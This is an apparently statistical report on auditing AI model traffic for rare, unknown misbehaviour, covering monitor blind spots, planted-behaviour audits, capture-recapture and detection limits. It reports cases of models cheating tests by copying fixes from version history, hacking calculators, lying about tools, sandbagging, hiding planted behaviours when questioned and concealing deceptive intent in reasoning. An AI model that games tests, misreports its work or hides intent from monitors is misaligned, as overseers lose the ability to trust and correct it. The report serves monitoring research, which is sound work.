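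Once a reviewer understands the pattern, they can add examples of it to an ordinary grader's instructions. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of four models used to detect cheating. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen case of cheating a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. The AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have drawn its attention away from other forms of cheating. A developer who discovers a new failure should therefore test whether adding it to an existing monitor's instructions makes the monitor worse at detecting other failures.

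### At 3 cases in 100,000

The iQuest cluster was about 700 times as common as a failure at the GPT-5.4 threshold. Even cheating on ImpossibleBench, the rarest behaviour on which Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope, was nearly 400 times as common. These comparisons are inexact because the Hodoscope figures are shares of actions and the threshold applies to responses, but the difference in scale is clear.

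A reviewer who reads items at random will need to read, on average, 1 divided by the incidence to find the first case. At an incidence of 2.86 per 100,000, that is about 35,000 items. If Hodoscope's largest reduction in reading still applied, the reviewer would need to read about 1,500, which would take 25 hours at one minute each. Hodoscope's reading list stops at 500 actions per group by default, so the list would have to be longer.

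However, there is no particular reason to expect a 23-fold saving. In all three tests, Hodoscope found the first case within about four actions, so the saving depended mainly on how long random reading took. The saving could be thousands-fold for a rare failure that still formed a visible cluster, but there might be none if the failure did not form one.

The width of the bumps in the density estimate suggests that a failure this rare would not be visible with the present settings. Hodoscope sets the width by

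h = 1.06 × σ × n^(−1/5),

where σ is the spread of the points on the map and n is their number. If the points have a roughly bell-shaped spread, a bump in an area of average density covers about

n × h² / σ² ≈ 1.12 × n^(3/5)

points. That is about 160 for the 4,006 iQuest actions and about 3,600 for a sample of 700,000. In the iQuest data, 79 tightly bunched actions would raise the local density by about 97%, while chance would vary it by about 8%. In the larger sample, 20 tightly bunched cases would raise it by about 1.1%, and chance would vary it by about 1.7%. The failure would be lost in the noise. Narrower bumps would make small clusters easier to see, but they would also produce many more red patches by chance.

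Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster if it occurs in very few runs. They suggest that finding it would probably require further assumptions or some targeted supervision.

Comparing groups could still work at this incidence if something else separated the failures cleanly from ordinary responses. Suppose a developer sorts 700,000 responses from each of two models into 1,000 clusters and wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm across all of them. A cluster with 16 responses from the new model and none from the old one would be enough to raise an alarm. At the threshold, a new failure would appear 20 times on average and would reach 16 about 84% of the time. But if the same cluster also held 1,000 ordinary responses from each model, the counts would be about 1,020 and 1,000, and the developer couldn't tell the extra 20 from chance variation,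 which alone would make the counts differ by about 45.

A practical search could therefore start with an open-ended review to discard most of the ordinary responses, then compare the remaining notes between models. In the earlier example, the review cut 700,000 responses to about 7,000 notes. Twenty cases would be 0.3% of those notes, about 100 times their share of the traffic, but still below the incidences at which Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope.

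### When both groups have the fault

A comparison finds differences, so it can miss a fault that both groups have. If a failure is equally common in the old and new models, the density difference is zero on average, however serious the failure is. For example, the rate of fabricated facts rose by only 20% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If nobody had described this failure before, a comparison of the two models would have had to find it from that increase, although it occurred more than 2,000 times in the GPT-5.4 sample.

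The signal can weaken even if the models are not identical in this respect. On Commit0, the patch lowered the scores of MiniMax-M2.5 and four other models. Hodoscope could still highlight the copying because MiniMax-M2.5 did it so often and because the comparison averaged over 14 other models, most of which were not among those five. Comparing MiniMax-M2.5 with just one other model that used the version history heavily might have shown little difference.

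Using several kinds of baseline reduces this risk. A much older model may lack a habit that has grown over several generations, as the goblin metaphors did at OpenAI. A model from another company may lack a fault caused by one company's training methods. Comparing the same model on two kinds of task can expose behaviour that every model shows, but only on some tasks. None of these comparisons will help with a fault that all models show on all tasks. An open-ended review works better there because it needs no baseline.

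Differences in the traffic can also produce false leads. METR ran Anthropic Insights on coding conversations from a period that included the release of a new Claude model, to compare usage before and after. In such data, a new cluster may mean that the model has changed, or only that people have started to ask for different things. Deployment simulation could help separate the two, because both models would answer the same requests.

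*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) links changes in a model's behaviour to the training examples that may have caused them. It takes a random sample of real user prompts and represents the change in behaviour on each prompt as a vector. It also represents each training example as a vector, then clusters the similarities between the two sets. The clusters included changes in formatting and length, as well as a set of contaminated training examples. A developer can use these results to decide where to look for the cause of an unfamiliar behaviour. But because the prompts are a random sample, they may not include any that trigger a very rare behaviour.

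## How can one find out what the monitor fails to recognise?

An audit can miss a new failure type because it flags too few of the cases, or because it sees nothing wrong with any of them. One formula covers both. Let b be the probability that the audit cannot recognise a new type at all, s the probability that it flags any one case of a type it can recognise, and m the number of flagged cases it needs. In a sample of N responses, the chance of finding a type with incidence θ is

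(1 − b) × Pr[Binomial(N, s × θ) ≥ m].

A larger sample can make up for a low s, the share of cases the audit flags. If the audit flags half the cases and needs ten flags, the lowest incidence it can detect in 700,000 responses doubles from 2.86 to 5.71 per 100,000. Doubling the sample to 1.4 million responses brings it back to 2.86.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same adjustment in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, where they tested AI "scanners" that read records of agents' test runs and look for flaws in the tests. They wanted to know how many clean records would rule out a flaw affecting 5% of runs. The rule of three gives 60 for a reader who catches every case. They asked for about 75 if human readers catch 80% of cases, and about 120 if a scanner catches half. These numbers are close to 60 ÷ 0.8 and 60 ÷ 0.5.

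Collecting more data does not reduce b. For an audit that needs ten flagged cases, the table gives the chance of finding a type of misbehaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 responses.

| Types it cannot recognise (b) | Cases it flags otherwise (s) | 700,000 responses | 1.4 million | 7 million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0% | 50% | 54% | 99.5% | 100% |
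| 30% | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 38% | 70% | 70% |

Real audits will recognise some types only part of the time. An audit might flag 1% of a type's cases, for example those in which the model describes what it is doing unusually plainly. For a rare type, this is nearly as bad as flagging none, because the type would have to occur in 286 of every 100,000 responses to meet the threshold in a sample of 700,000.

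### Behaviour that looks routine

Zhong and colleagues, who developed Hodoscope, give a clear example of a type of misbehaviour that a monitor can miss. A coding agent was supposed to fix a software fault but used the command "git log" to find the official fix in the project's history. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious, the model classified it as "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the exploit, the model immediately identified the problem.

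This was one run with one judge, so it can't be used to estimate b, but it shows why more cases may not help. If the judge had given the same answer for all 79 such actions in the iQuest data, it would have passed every one. The judge could understand the exploit but did not treat it as something to look for. Zhong and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included few descriptions of this kind of cheating.

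Researchers can measure such failures more systematically by training a behaviour into a model and asking an auditor to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

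The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best added tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read records from Petri, a separate tool for testing models, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. So one auditing method may find a behaviour that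 another usually misses.

These rates are not estimates of b for an audit of live traffic. The agent knew that there was something to find, and it had to provoke the behaviour before it could recognise it, whereas an auditor of live traffic reads whatever users happened to provoke. But some runs failed even though the agent had the evidence. One model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, yet the agent mistook it for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). An auditor of live traffic could make the same mistake when comparing a new behaviour with a list of known ones.

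Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. In the other, auditors could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests when they could only question the models and not inspect their internal workings.

### People searching for rare targets

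Most monitoring systems rely on people to confirm what the models flag, and people often miss things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues first tested this in visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

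Trained searchers have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It estimated separately how well people distinguish targets from other items and how much evidence they require before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to distinguish targets, but it made them require much more evidence (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations). That figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects.

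The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. With rare targets, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of chatbot traffic rarely get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. It could even reverse, since Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people without feedback began to count milder examples as targets when real ones became rare. Someone who has read hundreds of harmless notes might start to call ordinary clumsiness misbehaviour.

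Searching images for a known object is also easier than auditing in one respect, because the participants know what they are looking for. The experiments therefore show how s can fall but do not measure b. If a model flags half of the real cases and the person who checks its flags misses 30% of those, together they find 35% of the real cases. This raises the threshold for 700,000 responses to 8.2 per 100,000.

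Whether reviewing more cases makes up for these misses depends on what causes them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of them to lapses of attention. A lapse can affect any case, so a reviewer who misses one example of a failure may well notice the next. But if reviewers require too much evidence, they may reject every example of a failure whose signs are always faint, however many they review.

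Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased the number of rare targets found was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also produced more false alarms. A monitoring team could similarly try giving its reviewers a batch with many known failures before each session.

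### What the chain of thought reveals

Some failures are visible in a response or in the record of tool use. For example, if a model claims that its tests passed, an auditor can check the log and see that it never ran them. Other failures, such as deliberate deception, may be visible only in the chain of thought. A model that reports finding no evidence may have searched and found none, or it may have avoided looking where it expected to find some.

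Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on reasoning that shows the model's intent. They say models' reasoning generally seems to do this today, but future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. The same audit could then stop detecting a whole type of failure when the developer changes the model, because all the cases come from that one model and may all lack the evidence at once.

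Training can cause this loss. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI research which found that suppressing "bad thoughts" in a chain of thought may hide deceptive intent without removing it. A developer who penalises a model for suspicious reasoning may therefore make its own audit worse.

Letting graders read the chain of thought has so far improved forecasts of known failures only modestly on average. Williams and colleagues forecast rates of misalignment from public chat data, using graders with and without access to the reasoning. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They expect the importance of the reasoning to vary by category. Many of the listed categories, such as inventing facts, leave evidence in the response itself, so this average is weak evidence about a new failure that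 exists only in the model's intentions.

### Planting failures

The most direct way to measure an audit is to give it failures whose location someone else knows. Suppose a developer wants to test an audit of 700,000 responses:

1. One team chooses several types of failure that are not on the list of known types and writes or collects about 20 cases of each, the number expected at the threshold.
2. It hides the cases in a copy of the sample and keeps a record of where they are.
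3. A second team, which doesn't know what the first has planted, runs the usual audit.
4. The first team counts how many types the audit reported and how many cases of each it flagged.

The count of types gives an estimate of b, and the count of cases gives an estimate of s. Twenty cases of a type are usually enough to tell whether the audit cannot recognise it or recognises it but often misses it. If the audit could recognise a type but flagged only one case in five, it would have about a 1% chance of flagging none of the 20 (0.8^20), so if it flags none, it probably does not recognise the type.

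Measuring s without planted cases would take a lot of traffic. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to get a usable estimate of their scanners' sensitivity. If 3 in 100,000 responses were flawed, a developer would have to search about 3.3 million responses to find that many, even with a method that missed none.

The number of types matters more than the number of cases when the aim is to estimate b. If an audit finds all n planted types, the lower 95% bound on its recall (the share of types it recognises) is the value R at which such a success would have only a 5% chance of happening:

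R^n = 0.05, so R = 0.05^(1/n).

| Planted types, all found | Lower 95% bound on recall |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 598 | 99.5% |

OpenAI's one success, with calculator hacking, belongs in the first row. To support a recall of 90%, an audit would need 29 successes without a miss, or 45 successes out of 46. The last row shows the recall required for each type if ten new types were present and the developer wanted no more than about a 5% chance of missing any. Testing for that recall would take 598 separate types of misbehaviour, and nobody is likely to invent that many.

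A smaller test could still be worth running. If an audit found 24 of 30 planted types, the estimate of b would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%. The developer would probably learn more from the six missed types than from the estimate, because it could look for what they had in common.

All of these bounds assume that the planted types are a fair sample of the unknown ones, which is doubtful. People can only plant failures they have thought of, and a language model trained on human writing may well have learned about those too. Unknown failures are likely to be harder to notice, since everyone has overlooked them so far. Invented cases may also be more blatant than real ones, or stand out because their style differs from the surrounding traffic.

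How a failure is planted also affects how often an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, every planting method used the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. A developer who used only the first method would therefore have rated its auditor more than twice as highly as one who used only the second. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their harder models may be easier to audit than models whose faults develop more diffusely.

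Mohl and colleagues altered tests to create artificial flaws because natural ones were too scarce to develop their scanners with, but they left the artificial flaws out of the final evaluation. Similar caution applies to testing an audit with planted failures. An audit that misses obvious planted failures will probably miss subtle real ones, but an audit that catches the planted failures may still miss the real ones.

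### Holding out a known category

A developer can test the audit with a type of failure already found in live traffic, so that neither the cases nor the conversations around them have to be invented. The developer removes that category from the list and from the audit's instructions, then runs the audit again and checks whether the audit reports it as a new type.

OpenAI could do this with the GPT-5.4 sample. Eight of the categories OpenAI tracks cover misalignment, which the audit was looking for, and all eight occurred more often than the threshold. If the audit rediscovered each of them in turn, the lower bound on its recall would rise from 5% to 69%. Most of these failures are common, so OpenAI should first remove most of their cases from the sample. For example, lying about tools occurred about 1,450 times. OpenAI could keep 20 of those cases at random and remove the rest to test whether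 the audit can find such a failure at the threshold.

If the audit puts the held-out cases in a related category, for example by labelling calculator hacking as lying about tools, the developer should count that as a miss, even though the audit flagged every case.

Held-out categories have their own bias, since they include only failures that somebody noticed. Descriptions of these failures may also be in the auditing model's training data. For example, OpenAI has publicly described calculator hacking, so a model trained after that could recognise it from memory. Using an auditing model trained before the first public description avoids this problem, but it tests a weaker auditor than the one in use.

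In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a monitor trained on known misbehaviour catches other kinds. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples and tested it on unseen specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is set or scored. The monitor missed 49% of these cases before training and 70% afterwards. When they trained it only on insecure code, it caught every insecure-code test case but missed 86% of specification gaming in code.

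A larger 8B model showed the same pattern, though neither model is comparable to those that large developers use. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an audit by its score on the failures it was built to detect, because a monitor that catches every known failure may have become worse at detecting other failures.

A monitor that misses 70% of gaming cases might miss 70% of every kind, in which case s is 0.3 and a sample 3.3 times as large would make up for it. Or it might catch every case of some kinds and none of the others, in which case b is 0.7 and more data would not help. Anyone who tests a monitor should therefore report the results for each kind as well as the average.

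### Two independent audits

Planting and holding out both require the developer to know some failures in advance. Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many types of failure two audits have both missed, without anyone having to know what they are. An ecologist catches and marks some fish in a lake, releases them and later catches a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

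Suppose two audits search the same traffic separately. The first finds 12 types of failure, the second finds 9, and 6 types appear in both results. The second audit found 6 of the first one's 12 types, so its recall appears to be 50%. If its 9 types are half of the total, then

total = 12 × 9 / 6 = 18.

The two audits found 15 different types between them (12 + 9 − 6), which leaves an estimated three that both missed. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples, (12 + 1) × (9 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1, gives a total of 17.6 types with a standard error of about 2.4, so both audits could plausibly have missed anywhere from zero to about seven types.

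The method works only if the audits find something. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 found no new types, and if a second audit had also found none, the formula would divide zero by zero. To avoid this, the developer would have to hide the list of known types from both audits and count every type they found, including the known ones.

The formula also assumes that a type of failure found by one audit is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If the audits use two language models with similar training, the types that are easy for one to find will probably be easy for the other. That increases the overlap, which makes each audit look more thorough than it is and the estimated total too low.

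The effect of a complete blind spot is easy to calculate. Suppose there are T types, neither audit can recognise a share b of them, and the audits find the rest independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂. On average the first finds (1 − b)Tp₁ types, the second finds (1 − b)Tp₂, and both find (1 − b)Tp₁p₂. Putting these averages into the formula gives

total = (1 − b) × T.

If there were 27 types, 9 of which neither audit could detect, the estimate would be about 18. Capture–recapture can correct for types that one audit happened to miss, but not for types that neither could detect, because those types don't affect the overlap between the audits.

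The scanner results show how large the error can be. Mohl and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human reviewers on one kind of flaw, in which an agent could see the answer to its task. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases and Sonnet caught 42%. Together they caught 75%, so their catches overlapped on 37% of the cases, compared with the 29% expected if the scanners were independent. Someone without human labels who applied capture–recapture to the confirmed cases would have concluded that the two models had found about 94% of the total, when they had found 75%. On the other three kinds of flaw, the overlap was close to what independence would give, or slightly below it, but there were few confirmed cases.

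Adding more models of a similar kind may not help much. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) pooled the findings of five AI auditors on a scientific benchmark with known flaws. Together they exactly identified 83.3% of the flaws from the task descriptions, and 87.5% when they also had summaries of agents' runs. One of the five, Gemini 3.0 Flash, found 45.8% from the descriptions alone. If five auditors each had that recall and missed flaws independently, together they would miss less than 5%, but these five missed 16.7%.

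The assumption of independence is more reasonable if the two audits work in different ways. One might examine each response with its chain of thought, while the other uses Hodoscope, which exposed the git-history exploit that the judge had classified as routine. Developers should still treat the estimated total as a minimum, because it leaves out any type that neither method can recognise.

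## What limits does statistical theory set on detecting the unexpected?

A developer might try to avoid these blind spots by flagging whatever departs from ordinary traffic, without first defining misbehaviour. Statisticians have long studied versions of this problem. Their results show that a detector can do little without some assumptions about its target, and they show how much a rare failure must differ from ordinary traffic to be detectable.

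### No test is strong against everything

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution, here that of ordinary traffic. Its power against a particular departure is the probability that it raises an alarm when that departure is present. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proved that every such test has good power against only a limited number of kinds of small departure. Against all the others, it raises an alarm hardly more often than on ordinary data. Janssen calls this unsurprising, since a finite number of observations cannot separate infinitely many possibilities at once, but the proof also quantifies the total power available.

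Let α be the test's false-alarm rate and Bᵢ its power against departures of kind i. The kinds must be orthogonal, which roughly means that evidence for one is not evidence for another. Then

Σ (Bᵢ − α)² ≤ α × (1 − α) × (e^(K²) − 1),

where K is the size of the departures relative to sampling noise. The right-hand side is a fixed budget, and a test that spends more of it on one kind of departure has less left for the rest.

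Suppose a developer sorts 700,000 responses into 7,000 groups that normally hold 100 each. A count that averages 100 varies by about 10 through chance alone. If the 20 cases of a failure at the detectable-incidence threshold all land in one group, K is therefore 20/10 = 2. A developer who knew which group to watch could detect the excess about 64% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. For a developer who doesn't know, the budget is 2.55, and a test that treats all 7,000 groups alike has a power of at most

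0.05 + √(2.55 / 7,000) ≈ 0.069.

The next table repeats the calculation for smaller groups, always with 20 extra cases in one of them.

| Ordinary responses per group | Number of groups | Power if the group is known | Ceiling if all groups count alike |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 7,000 | 64% | 7% |
| 50 | 14,000 | 88% | 15% |
| 40 | 17,500 | 94% | 29% |
| 30 | 23,300 | 98% | none |

Real tests may perform well below these ceilings. But the ceiling rises quickly as fewer ordinary responses resemble the failure, and when 30 or fewer do, the formula no longer sets a limit. The theorem therefore matters most for failures that look much like normal work.

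The formula holds at any sample size only because it measures departures relative to sampling noise. That noise shrinks as data accumulate, so the usual tests will eventually detect a departure of fixed size. A test that covers more directions, meaning more kinds of departure, needs more data. According to *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003), the smallest departure that the best all-round test can detect, relative to noise, grows with the fourth root of the number of directions it covers. The size of a fixed departure relative to noise grows with the square root of the sample size, so covering 100 times as many directions takes about ten times as much data.

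Even a test that people regard as general detects some kinds of change better than others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, and Janssen reports that it is most sensitive to changes in the median. A failure that affects 2.86 in 100,000 responses can move the curve by at most 0.0000286 at any point. With 700,000 responses, the gap must exceed about 0.0016 to be significant at the 5% level, which is 57 times larger. Even with two billion responses, the largest shift the failure could cause would be slightly below the threshold.

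Janssen advises analysts to find out which departures a test detects best and to choose a test that suits their priorities. A developer should do the same with an anomaly detector. A language model that audits responses also detects some kinds of misbehaviour better than others, because it has learned in training which conduct people complain about. This makes it far more useful than a neutral test, but it also makes it miss the types described in the previous section.

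### Learning from ordinary examples alone

Instead of choosing a test, a developer could train a detector on ordinary traffic and have it flag any other kind of input, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The training data contain no abnormal inputs, so the detector has to work for whichever ones later turn up.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) analyses when a detector of unexpected inputs can be learned. In one setting it covers, ordinary and abnormal inputs never overlap, which should make detection easy. Even there, a detector can be learned if and only if the set of candidate classifiers contains every possible classifier, except possibly the one that labels everything abnormal.

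The proof that this condition is necessary shows that if the set lacks some other classifier, one can construct a combination of ordinary and abnormal inputs that no classifier in the set labels entirely correctly. The learner cannot prepare for that combination because its training data contain only ordinary inputs.

A learner that is allowed to choose any classifier can avoid the problem by accepting only the inputs seen in training and flagging everything else. This rule never misses an abnormal input. But almost every long chatbot response is worded differently from all earlier ones, so the rule would flag nearly all traffic. A usable detector has to accept some unfamiliar responses as ordinary, which requires an assumption about what abnormal ones look like.

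The theory may be too pessimistic. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that OOD detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed may vary between cases. Several of the negative results become positive under the second definition. This is only partly reassuring for a developer, because the amount of data needed may depend on unknown features of the problem.

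### How far a rare case must stand out

Many detectors give each response a single anomaly score, which is higher for stranger responses. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) draws on earlier results by the statistician Ingster to describe how high rare cases must score before anyone can tell that they exist. The required score depends on how rare the cases are and how many observations there are.

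They assume that ordinary scores follow a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the rare cases follow the same curve moved up by μ. With N responses and an incidence of θ, they describe rarity by β and the shift by r, where

θ = N^(−β) and μ = √(2 × r × ln N).

For β between ½ and 1, the boundary is

ρ(β) = β − ½ if β is at most ¾,

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is above ¾.

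As N grows, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks towards zero if r is above ρ(β), but every test ends up no better than guessing if r is below it.

For 700,000 responses and an incidence of 2.86 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000,

β = ln 35,000 / ln 700,000 = 10.46 / 13.46 = 0.777,

ρ(β) = (1 − √0.223)² = 0.279,

μ = √(2 × 0.279 × 13.46) = 2.74.

The failures must therefore score, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations above ordinary responses. About 2,150 ordinary responses would still score higher than the typical failure.

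Picking out individual cases takes a larger shift. Suppose the developer flags every score above μ, which catches half of the failures. The number of ordinary scores above μ is roughly N × e^(−μ²/2), leaving aside a factor that changes slowly. It matches the number of failures, N × θ, when

μ = √(2 × ln(1/θ)) = √(2 × ln 35,000) = 4.57.

In the notation above, this is the line r = β. Donoho and Jin chart a corresponding "estimable" region, where one can estimate the shifted values as well as detect that some exist. N does not appear in the formula, so more traffic makes it easier to detect that failures exist but not to pick out individual ones. With seven million responses, the boundary for detection falls from 2.74 to 2.27, while the boundary for picking out individual failures stays at 4.57.

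### From the boundary to a real sample

Both boundaries are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as N grows without limit. In a sample of 700,000, detection becomes reliable only well above the first boundary. The table shows results for an average of 20 failures, calculated from the exact bell curve. The middle column gives the chance that the highest score in the sample raises an alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

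| Shift of the failures (standard deviations) | Chance of an alarm | Failures among the 20 highest scores, on average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.00 | 6% | 0.4 |
| 2.74 | 16% | 1.9 |
| 3.50 | 57% | 5.5 |
| 4.00 | 88% | 8.7 |
| 4.57 | 99% | 12.5 |

At the theoretical boundary, the alarm goes off only 16% of the time. A better statistic would not help much, because the inequality behind Janssen's theorem limits any test to about 35%. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample needed close to the boundary can be enormous. Their simulation used a million observations, with cases shifted by 2.04, but those cases made up 1 in 1,000 observations, 35 times the share in this example.

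The last column is more encouraging. At a shift of 2.74, someone who read the 20 highest-scoring responses would see about two real failures on average, with about an 85% chance of seeing at least one. The boundary limits what anyone can conclude from the scores alone, but a reader who recognises the failure on sight also has the text of the responses as evidence.

At this incidence, looking at the highest score is also close to the best statistical strategy. When failures are more common than about 4.1 per 100,000, β falls below ¾ in a sample of this size, and the evidence lies in a slight surplus of moderately high scores. Donoho and Jin use a statistic called higher criticism to detect that surplus. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young researcher pleased to have 11 significant results from 250 tests, although chance alone would produce 12.5 at the 5% level.

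Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce. Donoho and Jin calculate that surplus at every significance level a, up to some maximum, and take the largest value:

HC = max over a of √N × (share significant at level a − a) / √(a × (1 − a)).

A developer can use the statistic without knowing in advance how common the failures are or how far their scores are shifted. In theory, it detects them whenever any test can. At 30 cases per 100,000, it could detect a shift of 1.7, while a test using only the highest score would require a shift of 1.9.

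### When the bell curve is wrong

All of these figures depend on knowing exactly how ordinary responses score. If users start making more varied requests and the standard deviation of ordinary scores rises from 1 to 1.1, the alarm based on the highest score would go off in 46% of samples containing no new failure, instead of 5%. Live traffic drifts like this all the time. Rare failures are especially hard to tell apart from drift because the evidence for them lies in the extreme tail, where small changes in the distribution of ordinary scores have large effects.

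Genetics research has the same problem. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, applied their statistic to gene activity in two kinds of leukaemia. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed that the scores of unaffected genes followed a bell curve, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the real data to see what chance would produce. Both results are significant at the 5% level, but a developer checking many scores every week would treat them very differently.

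*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops tests for when the distribution of ordinary scores is unknown but symmetric. The low scores can then serve as a control for the high ones. However, anomaly scores often have a longer tail on the high side, which would make such a test falsely indicate a surplus of failures.

Donoho and Jin obtain the same boundary for some distributions other than the bell curve, again assuming that the distribution of scores for ordinary responses is known. Less is settled when each response has several scores that cannot sensibly be reduced to one. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) extends the theory in that direction, but notes that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give equally good tests for such scores.

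### Estimating what has not appeared

A developer may also want to know how much misbehaviour belongs to types that have not appeared in the sample. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen. Alan Turing worked on another version during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire (2000) relate in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that German naval operators chose three-letter sequences for their Enigma machines from a book, and tended to choose some more often than others. Turing wanted to estimate the chance that the current sequence had already been used. I. J. Good, who had worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

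Their estimate uses the types that appear exactly once. Let pⱼ be the probability that a draw belongs to type j. After n independent draws, the type is still unseen with probability (1 − pⱼ)^n. The probability that the next draw belongs to any unseen type, called the missing mass, therefore averages

E[M₀] = Σ pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)^n.

A type appears exactly once with probability n × pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)^(n−1). If S₁ is the number of such types, then

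E[S₁] / n = Σ pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)^(n−1).

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pⱼ in each term, and they are never more than 1/n apart. So S₁/n, the share of draws whose type appears only once, is a nearly unbiased estimate of the missing mass.

Here is an invented audit log with 200 confirmed cases of misbehaviour.

| Cases per type | Number of types | Total cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 88, 48, 27, 14, 8, 5, 4 and 2 | 8 | 196 |
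| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 200 |

The estimated chance that the next confirmed case belongs to an unseen type is 4/200, or 2%. If the 200 cases came from 700,000 responses, the estimated chance that the next response is a case of an unseen type is 4/700,000, or 0.57 per 100,000. The second estimate treats harmless responses as one more type, which has certainly appeared more than once.

### How much the estimate can guarantee

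An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a particular sample. McAllester and Schapire proved an upper bound that holds for any distribution of types. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M₀ ≤ S₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n).

At 95% confidence, the margin for 200 cases is 65 percentage points, so the bound allows a chance of up to 67% that the next case belongs to an unseen type. For 700,000 responses, the margin is

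4.56 × √(ln 60 / 700,000) = 0.011,

or 1.1%. Even if no type had appeared exactly once, the bound would allow 1,100 of every 100,000 responses to belong to unseen types. That is nearly 400 times the detectable-incidence threshold.

The true share would almost certainly be much lower. If 1.1% of responses belonged to types so rare that each was unlikely to appear twice, about 7,700 responses in the sample would be the only example of their type. The invented log has only four such responses. The theorem's margin doesn't shrink to reflect this, because it depends only on the sample size and the confidence level.

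A better estimator would not remove the problem for every distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.25/n. For n = 700,000 responses, even the best estimator therefore has a typical error of at least about 60 per 100,000 on its worst-case distribution.

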